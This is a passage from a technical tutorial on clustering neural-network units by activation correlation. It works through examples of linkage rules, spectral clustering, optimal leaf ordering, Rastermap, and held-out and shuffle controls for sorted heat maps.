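A common distance is 1 − r, which is 0 for channels that rise and fall together perfectly, 1 for uncorrelated channels and 2 for exact opposites. Hierarchical clustering starts with every channel in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. This requires a rule for the distance between clusters that contain several channels. Average linkage, which *MIS-HCC* (2026) uses with a different channel distance to compress medical imaging networks, takes the mean over all pairs with one channel in each cluster:

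```
d(U, V) = (1 / (|U| × |V|)) × Σ d(i, j)    for i in U and j in V
```

Channels 1 and 2 are closest, so they join first, at a distance of 0.1. Channels 3 and 4 join next, at 0.2. The four distances between the two pairs are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, so the pairs join at the average, 0.8. A dendrogram shows these joins as a tree, with the height of each join giving its distance. The tree does not fix the left-to-right order of the channels, which matters for the heat maps in the next section.

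Single linkage uses the smallest of the four distances and would join the pairs at 0.7, while complete linkage uses the largest and would join them at 0.9. All three rules give the same tree here, but single linkage can produce long chains in a real layer. If each channel has a correlation of 0.9 with the next one in a series, single linkage puts the whole series in one cluster at a distance of 0.1, even if the first and last channels are uncorrelated.

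### Units with opposite signs

Now add a fifth unit that has a correlation of −0.9 with unit 1, −0.8 with unit 2, −0.2 with unit 3 and −0.1 with unit 4. Its place in the tree depends on whether the distance ignores the sign of the correlation:

| Distance | From unit 5 to unit 1 | Where unit 5 joins the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − r | 1.9 | Last, at 1.5, after the two pairs have joined |
| 1 − \|r\| | 0.1 | With units 1 and 2, at 0.15 |

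*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes two cells, numbers 48 and 123, in an LSTM trained on newspaper text. Both carried information about verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. The distance 1 − |r| is better for finding cells that carry related information, while 1 − r is better for finding cells that are active together. If a cluster formed with 1 − |r| contains opposing units, they will partly cancel out when its activity is averaged unless their signs are flipped first.

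Strong negative correlations are less common among convolutional channels that output only zero or positive values. If two such channels are each active on a tenth of the images, always at the same strength, and never on the same image, their correlation is only −0.11. So neither distance shows that the two channels are never active together.

### Reducing a map to one number

For convolutional channels, step 1 also involves reducing each map to one number. Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, list the maximum, the mean and the average of the squared values as typical choices. Another is the L1 norm, the sum of the values without their signs. Here is how these treat two maps with 16 positions each:

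| Reduction | One position at 8, the rest at 0 | Every position at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 |
| Maximum | 8 | 1 |
| L1 norm | 8 | 16 |
| Mean of squares | 4 | 1 |

The mean and the L1 norm rank the second map higher, while the other two measures rank the first higher. A channel that detects small objects may therefore correlate with different channels depending on which of the four measures is used. If a channel has no negative values, its L1 norm is its mean multiplied by the number of positions, so the two give identical correlations. These correlations can differ a lot for ConvLSTM states, where positive and negative values may cancel in the mean.

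All four reductions discard position. Imagine a channel that responds to sky at the top of landscape photographs and another that responds to grass at the bottom. With maps of two by two positions and three photographs, their activations might be:

| Photograph | Sky channel (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) | Grass channel | Mean of each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 |
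| 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The means match exactly, so r is 1. Using the maximum instead of the mean also gives 1. If we compare the channels position by position, treating the maps as two lists of 12 numbers, r is −0.14. *Hierarchical Spatio-Channel Clustering for Efficient Model Compression in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also compares channels pixel by pixel, within regions of the image.

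Position-by-position comparison can make the opposite mistake and separate channels that most people would want in the same group. For example, two channels might detect the left and right sides of the same thin line, so that their responses are always one pixel apart and never overlap. Computing both versions is useful because a pair that correlates after pooling but not position by position probably responds to different parts of the same scenes. The position-by-position version has far more columns, but neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, so they don't count as independent observations.

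### k-means and spectral clustering

k-means is a simpler algorithm than hierarchical clustering. It starts with k centres, assigns each unit to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its units, and repeats until nothing changes. Usually it works on the activations themselves, so the scale of the activations matters. Consider units with activations of (1, 2, 3), (10, 20, 30) and (3, 2, 1) on three images. The first two have a correlation of 1 but are about 34 apart, whereas the first and third have a correlation of −1 and are only 2.8 apart. Standardising each row fixes this, because the squared distance between standardised rows is proportional to 1 − r.

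Spectral clustering treats the units as points in a network, with similarities as the strengths of the links, and looks for a cut that separates weakly linked parts. It finds the cut from the eigenvectors of a matrix made from those similarities. One version, used by Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tries to maximise a score called modularity:

```
Q = Σ over clusters of [ (share of all similarity inside the cluster)
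                         − (share of all similarity attached to its units)² ]
```

The squared term is the amount of similarity expected inside the cluster if links were independent of the grouping. In the four-channel example, the six correlations add up to 2.5. The link between channels 1 and 2 is 0.9 / 2.5, or 36% of the total. If half of each link is assigned to each of its two channels, channels 1 and 2 together account for 52% of the total. Their cluster contributes 0.36 − 0.52², or about 0.09, and so does the cluster of channels 3 and 4, so Q is about 0.18. Q is 0 if all four channels are in one cluster and −0.25 if each is in its own.

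The algorithm finds the split without trying every grouping by computing the leading eigenvector of the matrix of actual minus expected similarities. In this example the vector is roughly (0.54, 0.46, −0.46, −0.54), and the signs of its entries put channels 1 and 2 in one group and channels 3 and 4 in the other. The algorithm then tries to split each group again and stops when no split raises Q. Lange and colleagues follow this with a random search that moves single units between clusters. Because their method needs non-negative similarities, they take absolute values, so opposing units can end up in the same cluster.

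### Choosing the number of clusters

A dendrogram can be cut at any height. Cutting the example at 0.5 leaves two clusters, and cutting it at 0.15 leaves three, with channels 3 and 4 each in its own cluster. The long gap between the joins at 0.2 and 0.8 is a reason to prefer two clusters.

Other projects choose the number of clusters for practical reasons. *MIS-HCC* can set it according to how much the network should be compressed. *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026) divides a 21-layer sound-generating network into three sections and uses k-means with six clusters in each, so one cluster can include units from several layers. These numbers may suit each project's purpose, but they are not estimates of how many kinds of unit exist.

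Automatic scores can't settle the question either. Six units evenly spaced along a line, at positions 1 to 6, have no gaps that would suggest groups. With k = 2, k-means can return {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and with k = 3, it can return {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Units 3 and 4 are separated when k = 2 but grouped together when k = 3. The silhouette score, which rewards compact and well-separated clusters, is about 0.51 for two clusters and 0.42 for three. Choosing the higher score would therefore mean choosing two clusters, with a fairly good score, although the data contain none. Channels that prefer edges at gradually changing angles could easily form a continuum like this.

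Neuroscientists have the same problem with real neurons. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, trained convolutional networks to predict how neurons respond to images and videos. For each neuron, the network learns a list of weights that describes which visual features drive that neuron. The researchers clustered these lists and added a term to the training loss that pulled them towards cluster centres. They repeated the training from different random starts and compared the resulting clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

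The index was 0.96 for neurons from marmoset retinas, where biologists had already established distinct types, and the clusters matched those types almost perfectly. For the mouse visual cortex, the researchers tried between 5 and 60 clusters. The extra training term roughly doubled the index compared with ordinary clustering, but no number of clusters stood out. They concluded that these neurons probably form a continuum. The retina result strengthens that conclusion because it shows that the method can find types when they exist, though it might still miss small or overlapping types in the cortex.

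The plots were less reliable than the index. As the researchers strengthened the clustering term, the neurons separated into clearer islands in the plots. But beyond a certain strength, the network predicted responses less well and the groupings did not become more repeatable. At those strengths, the islands were at least partly an artefact of the clustering term.

Untrained networks also yield clusters. Lange and colleagues studied 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, and 500 with random weights. Each hidden layer had 64 units, and the method typically found between two and six clusters whether or not the network was trained. They think this number reflects the digits more than what the networks learned. A later section explains how to use random groups and shuffled activations to test whether clusters could have arisen by chance.

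### Other reasons why channels correlate

**The choice of images** can create or remove a correlation. Suppose the dog and grass channels mentioned earlier are each on when their subject is present and off otherwise. If 40 of 100 photographs show a dog on grass, 10 a dog indoors, 10 grass without a dog and 40 neither, the correlation is 0.6. With 25 of each kind it is 0, although the network hasn't changed. A cluster of "outdoor animal" channels may therefore reflect where people photograph animals more than how the network is organised. Repeating the clustering on a second collection with different combinations of objects and backgrounds would help to show which explanation is right.

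Image contrast can drive many channels at once, which can make otherwise uncorrelated channels correlate. On four low-contrast images, two channels might have activations of (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), which have a correlation of 0. If tripling the contrast triples every activation, the channels also have a correlation of 0 on the high-contrast versions. But across all eight images, their correlation is 0.64. Computing correlations separately for images with similar contrast can check for this effect, and gives 0 in this example.

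Subtracting each image's average activation across the layer can create correlations that were not in the original activations. In a layer of only two channels, one channel is always as far above the average as the other is below it, so their correlation becomes −1 whatever their original activations were. The effect is usually much smaller in a large layer.

**Redundancy** also produces strong correlations. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) cites earlier reports that many channels in VGG16, a widely used image classifier, are highly correlated. Lange and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly silences units during training, increased modularity, although they had expected a decrease. Dropout affected modularity much more than the other two regularisation methods they tried, but had little effect on the number of clusters. They suggest that dropout makes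 units behave like near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one can replace another that is missing.

Correlation can identify real clusters of channels that respond almost identically, but it can entirely miss groups whose channels play different roles in the same computation. For example, a network might recognise dogs by combining one channel for dogs facing left with another for dogs facing right. Since most photographs of dogs would activate only one of them, the two channels might have little correlation, or even a negative one.

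### RNNVis groups cells and words together

RNNVis, a tool from Ming and colleagues, groups the units of a recurrent network by the words they respond to. A unit's expected response to a word is the average change in its value when the network reads that word. If reading "buy" moves a unit's value from 0.2 to 0.5 in one sentence and from 0.1 to 0.2 in another, its expected response to "buy" is (0.3 + 0.1) / 2, or 0.2. For LSTMs, the researchers used changes in the cell state.

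The result is a table with words as rows and units as columns. RNNVis applies spectral co-clustering, which groups the rows and columns at the same time, so each cluster of units comes with a cluster of words that helps describe it. These words replace the separate description in step 7.

In an LSTM with 200 cells per layer, an expert asked for ten clusters. One word cluster consisted of prepositions such as "with" and "for", and another of modal verbs such as "would" and "could". A third mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns, which the researchers point out all help to specify a following noun. This explanation is plausible, but it's easy to find a common purpose after seeing the words.

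A second expert studied a GRU with 50 units that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. He asked for two clusters, expecting one for each sentiment. One set of words included "love" and "awesome", and the other included "never" and "not". The number of clusters was his choice, but the split between the words is informative because the algorithm had no information about sentiment.

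The negative cluster was missing obvious words such as "worst", which led the expert to suspect a problem with the training data. The data contained about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the researchers balanced the data and retrained the network, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%, and words such as "rude" and "worst" appeared in the negative cluster.

Averaging over sentences hides the effect of context. The same GRU responded more strongly to "though" after praise for the food than after a complaint about the staff, but the expected response averages the two responses. Ming and colleagues also found that most words change almost every unit, so assigning each unit to exactly one cluster simplifies a many-to-many relationship between words and units.

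### NeuroCartography and shared concepts

*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for image networks. The tool automatically groups neurons that detect the same concept and shows how the groups interact. According to *ConceptExplainer* (2022), it looks for neurons in the same layer that respond to the same set of images.

This is a different criterion from correlation over all images. Suppose two channels have eight of their ten strongest images in common. They share 8 of the 12 images in either list, which seems a good match, but their correlation over the full dataset may be low if one also responds moderately to cars and the other to furniture. Looking for shared images is a sensible way to find channels with the same strongest response, but the human experiments described earlier showed that the strongest images can leave out much of a unit's behaviour.

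### FlowGenesis and a second set of examples

*FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, October 2026) trains networks that add and remove neurons as they learn. The networks are sparse and recurrent, not convolutional, and use leaky-integrator neurons, which keep most of their previous value at each step and move part of the way towards a new one. Each network receives an image or a text as a fixed input and updates its neurons repeatedly before giving its answer.

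To study how a trained network is organised, Kazanskii recorded the final activations for 1,000 test examples. He used 500 of them to compute Pearson correlations (r) between neurons, then grouped the neurons into at most five clusters using average linkage, with 1 − r as the distance. He then kept the clusters fixed and recomputed the correlations on the other 500.

| Dataset | Correlations on the second 500 examples | Final test accuracy, approximately |
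|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | Three prominent groups | 87% |
| AG News (news texts) | Pronounced blocks, including one large group | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | Smaller, less coherent groups | 49% |

Kazanskii suggests that the regular shapes of clothes make neurons more likely to respond alike, whereas the more varied photographs in CIFAR-10 do not. Another explanation, consistent with the accuracies, is that the CIFAR-10 networks learned less. Each picture shows only one representative network, so we can't tell how much the groups vary between training runs.

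Using a second set of examples is good practice, because an algorithm can group neurons that correlate only by accident in the first set. But with 500 examples, chance usually shifts a near-zero correlation by only about 0.04, so most strong correlations should appear in the second set too. The second set also comes from the same dataset, so any correlation caused by unbalanced images or shared contrast would appear in both.

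### What drives a unit and what it affects

All these groupings depend on what units respond to. Lange and colleagues point out that one could just as well group units by their effects on the rest of the network. Three hypothetical units in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier show the difference:

| Unit | Responds to | Weight to output "7" | Weight to output "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A horizontal stroke at the top | 2 | 0 |
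| B | A horizontal stroke at the top | 0 | 2 |
| C | A long diagonal stroke | 2 | 0 |

Grouping channels by correlation would put A with B, because the same images activate both, while grouping them by effect would put A with C, because both are evidence for a 7.

Lange and colleagues call the first kind of similarity "upstream" and the second "downstream", and they tested two measures of each:

- **Covariance (upstream):** whether the two activations vary together across inputs. After normalisation, this is |r|.
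- **Input sensitivity (upstream):** whether small changes to the same pixels affect both units.
- **Output sensitivity (downstream):** whether small changes to the two units affect the same outputs.
- **Loss Hessian (downstream):** whether the effect of changing one unit on the network's error depends on the value of the other.

They clustered every layer of every network eight times, using each of the four measures with and without normalisation. Since the units and the clustering algorithm stayed the same, any differences between the resulting groups came from the definition of similarity.

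The eight versions gave less consistent results than the researchers had expected. On average, upstream measures tended to agree with each other about which units belonged together, as did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Strong L1 regularisation, a penalty on weight size that favours many near-zero weights, produced moderate agreement between the families, but only for the downstream measures without normalisation. With weak regularisation, even the upstream measures agreed little among themselves.

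The split between the families was already present in random networks, and training reduced it slightly, so the split isn't evidence that training taught these networks to separate inputs from effects. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was also present in random networks, but the agreement among upstream measures emerged only with training.

These were all fully connected networks with two hidden layers, trained on a simple task. Lange and colleagues expect the mismatch to hold more widely, but they leave larger and recurrent networks for future work. Convolutional channels might behave differently, but until someone tests that, it would be risky to assume that a group of correlated channels also has a shared effect on the output.

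## Ordering channels so that a heat map shows their groups

Clustering puts channels into groups, but a heat map also needs an order for its rows. The default is the channel number, which is arbitrary. If we swap channels 3 and 7 of a layer, along with the weights that the next layer applies to them, the network computes the same outputs. In an unsorted heat map, twenty similar channels in a layer of 512 will therefore usually appear as scattered stripes.

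Reordering the rows of a heat map can put similar rows side by side, where a reader will notice them, but it doesn't change their values, so it adds no information about the network. It can also make noise look organised, because the chosen order affects which similarities the reader sees.

### One tree, eight orders

The tree in the previous section joined channels 1 and 2, then channels 3 and 4, then the two pairs. At each join, either branch can come first. A tree with n channels has n − 1 joins, so it allows 2^(n−1) orders, which is eight for four channels. Here are four of them, with the distances (1 − r) between neighbouring rows. The other four are their mirror images.

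| Order | Distances between neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.2 | 1.2 |

All eight orders keep each pair together, but the last one in the table puts the two least similar channels, 1 and 4, next to each other. Optimal leaf ordering chooses the order with the smallest total, here 1, 2, 3, 4 or its mirror image, and leaves the tree unchanged.

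The clustering tree for a layer of 512 channels allows 2^511 orders, too many to try. Bar-Joseph, Gifford and Jaakkola (2001) published the first practical algorithm for finding the best order in *Fast optimal leaf ordering for hierarchical clustering*, and applied it to gene activity. The algorithm works upwards from the bottom of the tree. For each cluster, it stores the best order for every pair of end channels, since only the ends matter when the cluster joins another one. According to R Documentation's *order.optimal*, the running time of one version is proportional to the cube of the number of channels, so doubling the number of channels makes it take about eight times as long.

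The order doesn't show where one group ends and the next begins. Channels 1 and 2 are neighbours at a distance of 0.1, and so are channels 2 and 3 at a distance of 0.7. Because the algorithm places the most similar ends of groups together, separate groups can seem to blend. Drawing the tree beside the heat map, or leaving a gap between clusters, makes the boundaries visible.

### How CNNVis orders its rows

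CNNVis, the tool in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, averages each unit's activation over all the training images of each class. With ten classes, each unit has a list of ten averages. The tool clusters the units in a layer by these lists, then shows each cluster as a heat map with units as rows and classes as columns. The columns have the same order in every heat map so that users can compare clusters.

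Within each cluster, CNNVis looks for the row order that maximises the summed cosine similarity of neighbours:

```
cos(x, y) = Σ x_n × y_n / √( Σ x_n² × Σ y_n² )
```

Cosine similarity is Pearson's formula without subtracting the averages, and the two measures can give very different results. For example, two units with average activations of (5, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 5) on three classes have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a correlation of −0.5. Cosine similarity groups them together because both are active for every class, even though they prefer different classes.

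An exact search for the best order of N units takes a number of steps proportional to 2^N × N², which is about 420 million for 20 units and nearly a trillion for 30. CNNVis therefore divides large clusters into smaller ones, orders those, and merges the results.

The researchers added the reordering because early users liked the heat map but couldn't see any groups in it. The users belonged to a team of six experts who had helped to design the tool, and three of them were also authors of the paper, so their case studies are not an independent test. They worked with a network that classified small photographs into ten classes with an error of 11.33%:

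- **Too wide.** A version with four times as many units per layer had an error of 12.33% and fitted its training images much better than new ones. An expert saw several units in the early layers with nearly the same features, and the heat map showed that their activations were also very similar. He concluded that some were redundant, though he didn't report removing any to check.
- **Too narrow.** A version with a quarter of the units had an error of 17.39%. In a cluster made up mostly of truck units, one unit had about the same average activation for trucks and cars, so it could hardly help to tell them apart.
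- **Failed training.** After an expert changed the output function and the loss, training got stuck. He found clusters in which every unit had an activation of zero for every class, and these became more common in later layers. Most of the weights were negative, so the nonlinearity received negative inputs and output zeros, and units that output zero stop learning. He added batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to the nonlinearity, and the error fell to 9.43%.

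The last example is the most convincing because the diagnosis led to a repair that worked. But the ordering contributed little to the diagnosis, since rows full of zeros are easy to see in any order.

### Rastermap, step by step

CNNVis compares averages, so it ignores time. Stringer, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Rastermap*, describe a method for recordings of up to tens of thousands of neurons, in which some neurons become active shortly after others. It also works on artificial units:

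1. **Standardise** each unit's activity. The researchers also recommend subtracting the average across units at each time step, which can create the negative correlations described in the previous section. They then compress the data to a few hundred components.
2. **Cluster** the units into about 100 groups with a version of k-means that allows units in a group to follow the same pattern at different strengths.
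3. **Compare clusters at several delays.** Let c_i(t) be the standardised average activity of cluster i at time t, and T the number of time steps. The similarity of cluster i to cluster j is the highest value of their cross-correlation at any delay τ from zero up to a chosen limit:

```
S_ij = max over τ of (1/T) × Σ c_i(t − τ) × c_j(t)
```

4. **Reorder the clusters** until the table of similarities matches a target table as closely as possible.
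5. **Place single units.** Rastermap interpolates ten positions for each cluster, about 1,000 in all, and assigns each unit to the position whose activity correlates best with its own.

Because the delay in step 3 is never negative, S_ij is high when j follows i but can be low when j comes first. Suppose clusters A, B and C become active one after another, with similarities of 0.9 from A to B and from B to C, 0.5 from A to C, and 0.1 in every reverse direction. The target might give a weight of 1 to neighbours and 0.4 to clusters two places apart, counting only similarities from an earlier row to a later one. The score is the sum of each similarity times its weight:

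| Order | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B, A, C | 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.96 |
| C, B, A | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.24 |

Starting from B, A, C, Rastermap would try moving each cluster to every other position and would find that moving A to the front helps most. When no single move raises the score, it tries moving runs of two neighbouring clusters, then three, and so on. This helps it avoid leaving a well-ordered run in the wrong place.

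The target is a mixture of two tables. In one, similarity falls gradually with distance, and in the other, only immediate neighbours are similar. The user sets the balance with a "locality" parameter between 0 and 1. Stringer and colleagues chose 0.75 for recordings from mice running through virtual corridors, which showed sequences, and 0 for recordings from mice in darkness, which didn't. The setting is therefore partly a judgement about what the data contain, so readers need to know which value was used.

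A screen has too few pixels to give each of thousands of units its own row, so Rastermap averages neighbouring units into "superneurons". This reduces noise but hides any unit that differs from its neighbours. With fewer than about 200 units, as in many recurrent layers, Rastermap can skip the clustering and order the units directly.

### The benchmark and the Atari networks

Stringer and colleagues tested Rastermap on 6,000 simulated neurons in five sets. Two sets fired in sequence, two responded to stimuli in different ways, and one had a broad mixture of patterns. The researchers shuffled the neurons, then tried to recover the original order with Rastermap and with other methods, mainly t-SNE and UMAP, which place similar items close together on a line or a map.

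Over ten simulations, Rastermap ordered more triplets of neurons correctly than any other method in the two sequences and the mixed set. It did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on the two sets that responded to stimuli. It also mixed neurons from different sets less than the other methods, except in one set where all performed similarly. t-SNE tended to split a set into pieces that were far apart.

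The simulated data had the two properties that Rastermap assumes, sequences and a gradual decline in similarity. The researchers chose these because real recordings often have them, so the result is relevant to brains, but less so to a convolutional layer, which may have neither.

They also applied Rastermap to networks that play four Atari games. In Pong, it found sequences of units that repeated with each volley, with separate parts for the ball moving right and left. In Enduro, a driving game, the units fell into mostly separate groups for conditions such as night, fog and ice. The few units active in several conditions were generally in later layers. The sequences in Space Invaders and Seaquest were less orderly.

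In all four games, the units that estimate how good the current situation is were grouped together and had almost identical activity. Stringer and colleagues suggest that this part of the network may have received too little training signal for its units to differ.

These networks have no recurrent memory and receive only the last four frames, so a sequence of active units mainly reflects a sequence of events on the screen. The researchers computed the order from ten episodes and displayed one of those ten, so the figures don't show how well the order would suit a new episode.

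### When one order is not enough

A list gives each unit at most two neighbours, but a unit may resemble many others in different ways. For example, 16 edge detectors with four orientations and four sizes can be arranged in a four-by-four grid so that adjacent units are similar. The grid has 24 adjacent pairs and a list of 16 units has 15, so any order must separate at least nine similar pairs. If the list runs along the first row of the grid and back along the second, the first units of those two rows end up seven places apart.

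Stringer and colleagues found this problem in the responses of both mouse visual cortex and the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, to the same 5,000 natural images. The sorted heat maps looked largely unorganised, although neighbouring superneurons in the mouse data responded to similar image features. The neurons differed in position, orientation and level of detail, and a single order had to account for all of these properties. Splitting the data into 800 clusters instead of 100 preserved more of the closest neighbours in a simulation, but the researchers doubt that it makes such figures much easier to read.

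For this reason, a sorted heat map that shows no groups in a convolutional layer is weak evidence that the layer has none. Stringer and colleagues recommend other methods for such data, including maps with two or more dimensions.

### Sorting by peak turns noise into a diagonal

People often sort the rows of a time plot by the step at which each unit is most active. If the units peak one after another, this produces a diagonal band from one corner to the other. Random activity produces the same band, because every row has a highest value somewhere and sorting by its position lines those values up.

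In a row of 20 time steps of pure noise, the highest value averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the band can look striking. *Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory* (2024) notes that sorting can produce sequences even from random data, but reports that its own bands disappeared in shuffled data.

A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so "noise" here means whatever is specific to the chosen episodes. If a unit peaks at step 12 in one episode and at step 40 in the next, neither peak belongs to a sequence.

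Averaging across conditions before sorting doesn't remove the problem. *Parallel and functionally segregated processing of task phase and conscious content* (2018) sorted 1,083 neurons by the peak of their average response over four conditions, then displayed each condition in that order. Each condition contributed a quarter of the average, so all four panels would have shown a faint diagonal even without a sequence. The sequence may well be real, but this kind of figure can't establish that.

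### Order on one half, display the other

Computing the order from half of the trials and displaying the other half fixes this. Here are five units with made-up activations that contain no sequence. The rows are sorted by where each unit peaks in the first half, and bold marks the diagonal.

| Unit | Half used for ordering, steps 1 to 5 | Held-out half, steps 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | **9**, 3, 1, 5, 2 | **4**, 1, 8, 6, 3 |
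| 3 | 3, **8**, 0, 6, 5 | 6, **3**, 0, 4, 9 |
| 47 | 2, 4, **9**, 5, 1 | 8, 2, **5**, 1, 6 |
| 8 | 4, 1, 6, **8**, 0 | 0, 9, 5, **3**, 2 |
| 30 | 1, 4, 5, 3, **8** | 3, 6, 1, 7, **5** |

In the first half, the diagonal averages 8.4 and the other values about 3. In the held-out half, the diagonal averages 4.0 and the other values about 4.4, so the band disappears. The peaks in the held-out half come at steps 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4, which have a rank correlation of −0.1 with the original order. If the sequence were real, the band would also appear in the held-out half, though usually a little fainter, because chance raises some of the peaks in the first half.

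The same split works for trees and Rastermap, which also fit the order to the data. For a recurrent network, each episode should go entirely into one half, because neighbouring time steps are so alike that splitting an episode into odd and even steps would give two near-copies. For a convolutional network, crops of one photograph should stay together for the same reason.

In *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, Gonzalo Cogno, Obenhaus and colleagues (2023) recorded hundreds of neurons at a time while mice ran on a wheel in darkness. They found repeating sequences that lasted from tens of seconds to minutes. To check their sorting, they computed separate orders from the whole session, the first half and the second half.

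To compare two orders, they measured how many places apart each pair of neurons was in both. The sequences repeated, so they treated the order as a ring. In the order 1, 4, 5, 2, 3, neurons 1 and 5 are two places apart, and neurons 1 and 3 are only one apart because the ends meet. They then correlated the distances:

| Orders compared | Correlation in 15 sessions | 95th percentile for random orders |
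|---|---|---|
| Whole session and first half | 0.38 to 0.85 | 0.004 to 0.015 |
| Whole session and second half | 0.52 to 0.86 | 0.005 to 0.013 |
| First half and second half | 0.17 to 0.53 | 0.005 to 0.013 |

Only the last row compares separate data, since the whole session includes both halves. In that row, agreement was far above chance in all 15 sessions, but at least one session had a correlation of 0.17, so its order was only loosely repeatable.

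The sequences disappeared when the researchers left the neurons unsorted or shifted each neuron's activity by a random amount before sorting. The same sorting method found no such sequences in 19 sessions from visual cortex or 25 from a neighbouring region, so it does not produce them from just any data.

One can also hold out a whole condition when computing the order. *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* (2016) compared the order of peaks between trials with different delays. After random time shifts, the order in trials with a 10-second delay no longer predicted the order in trials with a 5-second delay. For a recurrent network, one might compute the order on short episodes and use it to display long ones. This would also show whether the sequence stretches or stops in longer episodes.

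As with Kazanskii's second set of examples, holding out data doesn't remove patterns that both halves share. If every episode begins with the same ten frames, a sequence driven by those frames will appear in both halves.

### What the caption needs

A reader can't judge a sorted heat map without knowing how the order came about. A caption for a hypothetical LSTM figure might read:

> The heat map shows all 256 hidden units, one per row, during episode 137, which was not used to order them. The rows follow the optimal leaf ordering of an average-linkage tree with distance 1 − r, computed on episodes 1 to 100. Colour shows the hidden state, standardised with each unit's mean and standard deviation from episodes 1 to 100 and cut off at −3 and 3.

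A heat map's caption should state the data used to order the channels, the similarity measure, the scaling, and whether the displayed data were held out. If each row averages several units, it should also give the number of units. The colour limits affect which groups are visible. In the Atari figures, white stands for a standardised value of 0 and black for 2.5, so a group of units that switched off together would be hard to see.

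Suzuki, Joho and colleagues (2026) report their scaling and Rastermap settings in *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics*, and used the order only for display. Their sorted plot of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of mice suggested a sequence that repeated on every trial. To test this, they trained a decoder on the unsorted activity from all trials but one, then used it to estimate how far through the remaining trial each moment was. The average error was about 10% of a trial, compared with 25% from guessing. In a sensory area whose sorted plot showed no consistent sequence, the error was about 22%.

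## Testing whether the groups are more than chance

Groups that reappear in held-out data can still have nothing to do with training. The images, the architecture or the slowness of the signals may have produced them, and even a group that did arise in training may matter no more to the network than any other units. Different controls rule out different explanations:

| Control | What stays the same | Explanation it can rule out |
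|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each channel's activations over the images | Each channel's own set of values | Unrelated channels happened to agree on these images |
| Shift each recurrent unit's activity in time | Each unit's slow changes | Slow changes happened to line up |
| Held-out inputs | The groups | The algorithm fitted accidents of the first set |
| Random groups from the same layer | Group size and layer | Any group of this size would score as well |
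| Untrained networks | Architecture and inputs | The groups exist without training |
| Other training runs | Architecture, data and training method | The groups depend on one set of starting weights |

None of these removes a correlation that comes from the photographs, like the one between the dog and grass channels described earlier, because every network trained on the same collection would get the same combinations.

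### Shuffling the activations

For a convolutional layer, the shuffle test goes as follows:

1. Cluster the real activations and record a score, such as the modularity Q.
2. Shuffle each channel's activations over the images, separately for each channel.
3. Cluster the shuffled table with the same settings, including the same rule for choosing the number of clusters, and record its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 m times, and count the number of shuffles, b, that score at least as high as the real data.

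The p value is then

```
p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)
```

With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01.

Step 3 is essential because a clustering algorithm looks for the best grouping and will find one even in noise. Suppose four unrelated channels have correlations of 0.05 (channels 1 and 2), 0.04 (3 and 4), 0.02 (1 and 4, 2 and 3) and 0.01 (1 and 3, 2 and 4). Grouping channels 1 and 2 together and 3 and 4 together gives a Q of about 0.10, compared with 0.18 for the strongly correlated channels in the earlier example. Multiplying all six correlations by ten would leave Q unchanged, since it depends only on their relative sizes. The formula that Lange and colleagues used subtracts an amount for chance, but that amount depends only on each unit's total similarity. We therefore need to know the Q of shuffled data before we can treat a positive Q as evidence of groups.

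Real layers pass this test easily. All the channels respond to the same photographs, so anything that affects many channels, such as contrast, will make their responses more correlated than shuffled ones. A stricter version shuffles each channel's responses only among photographs of the same class. If two channels correlate no more strongly than they do after this shuffle, their shared preference for certain classes is enough to explain the correlation.

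### Slow signals correlate by accident

Shuffling is the wrong control for a recurrent network because it removes the slow drift in the signals. An LSTM cell that keeps most of its value from one step to the next drifts up and down, and two such cells can easily drift in the same direction for a while even if they are unrelated.

The lag-one autocorrelation φ measures this slowness. It is the correlation between a signal and the same signal one step later. For two independent signals that each keep a fraction φ of their previous value and add fresh noise at every step, the standard deviation of their correlation over n steps is approximately

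```
SD(r) ≈ √( (1/n) × (1 + φ²) / (1 − φ²) )
```

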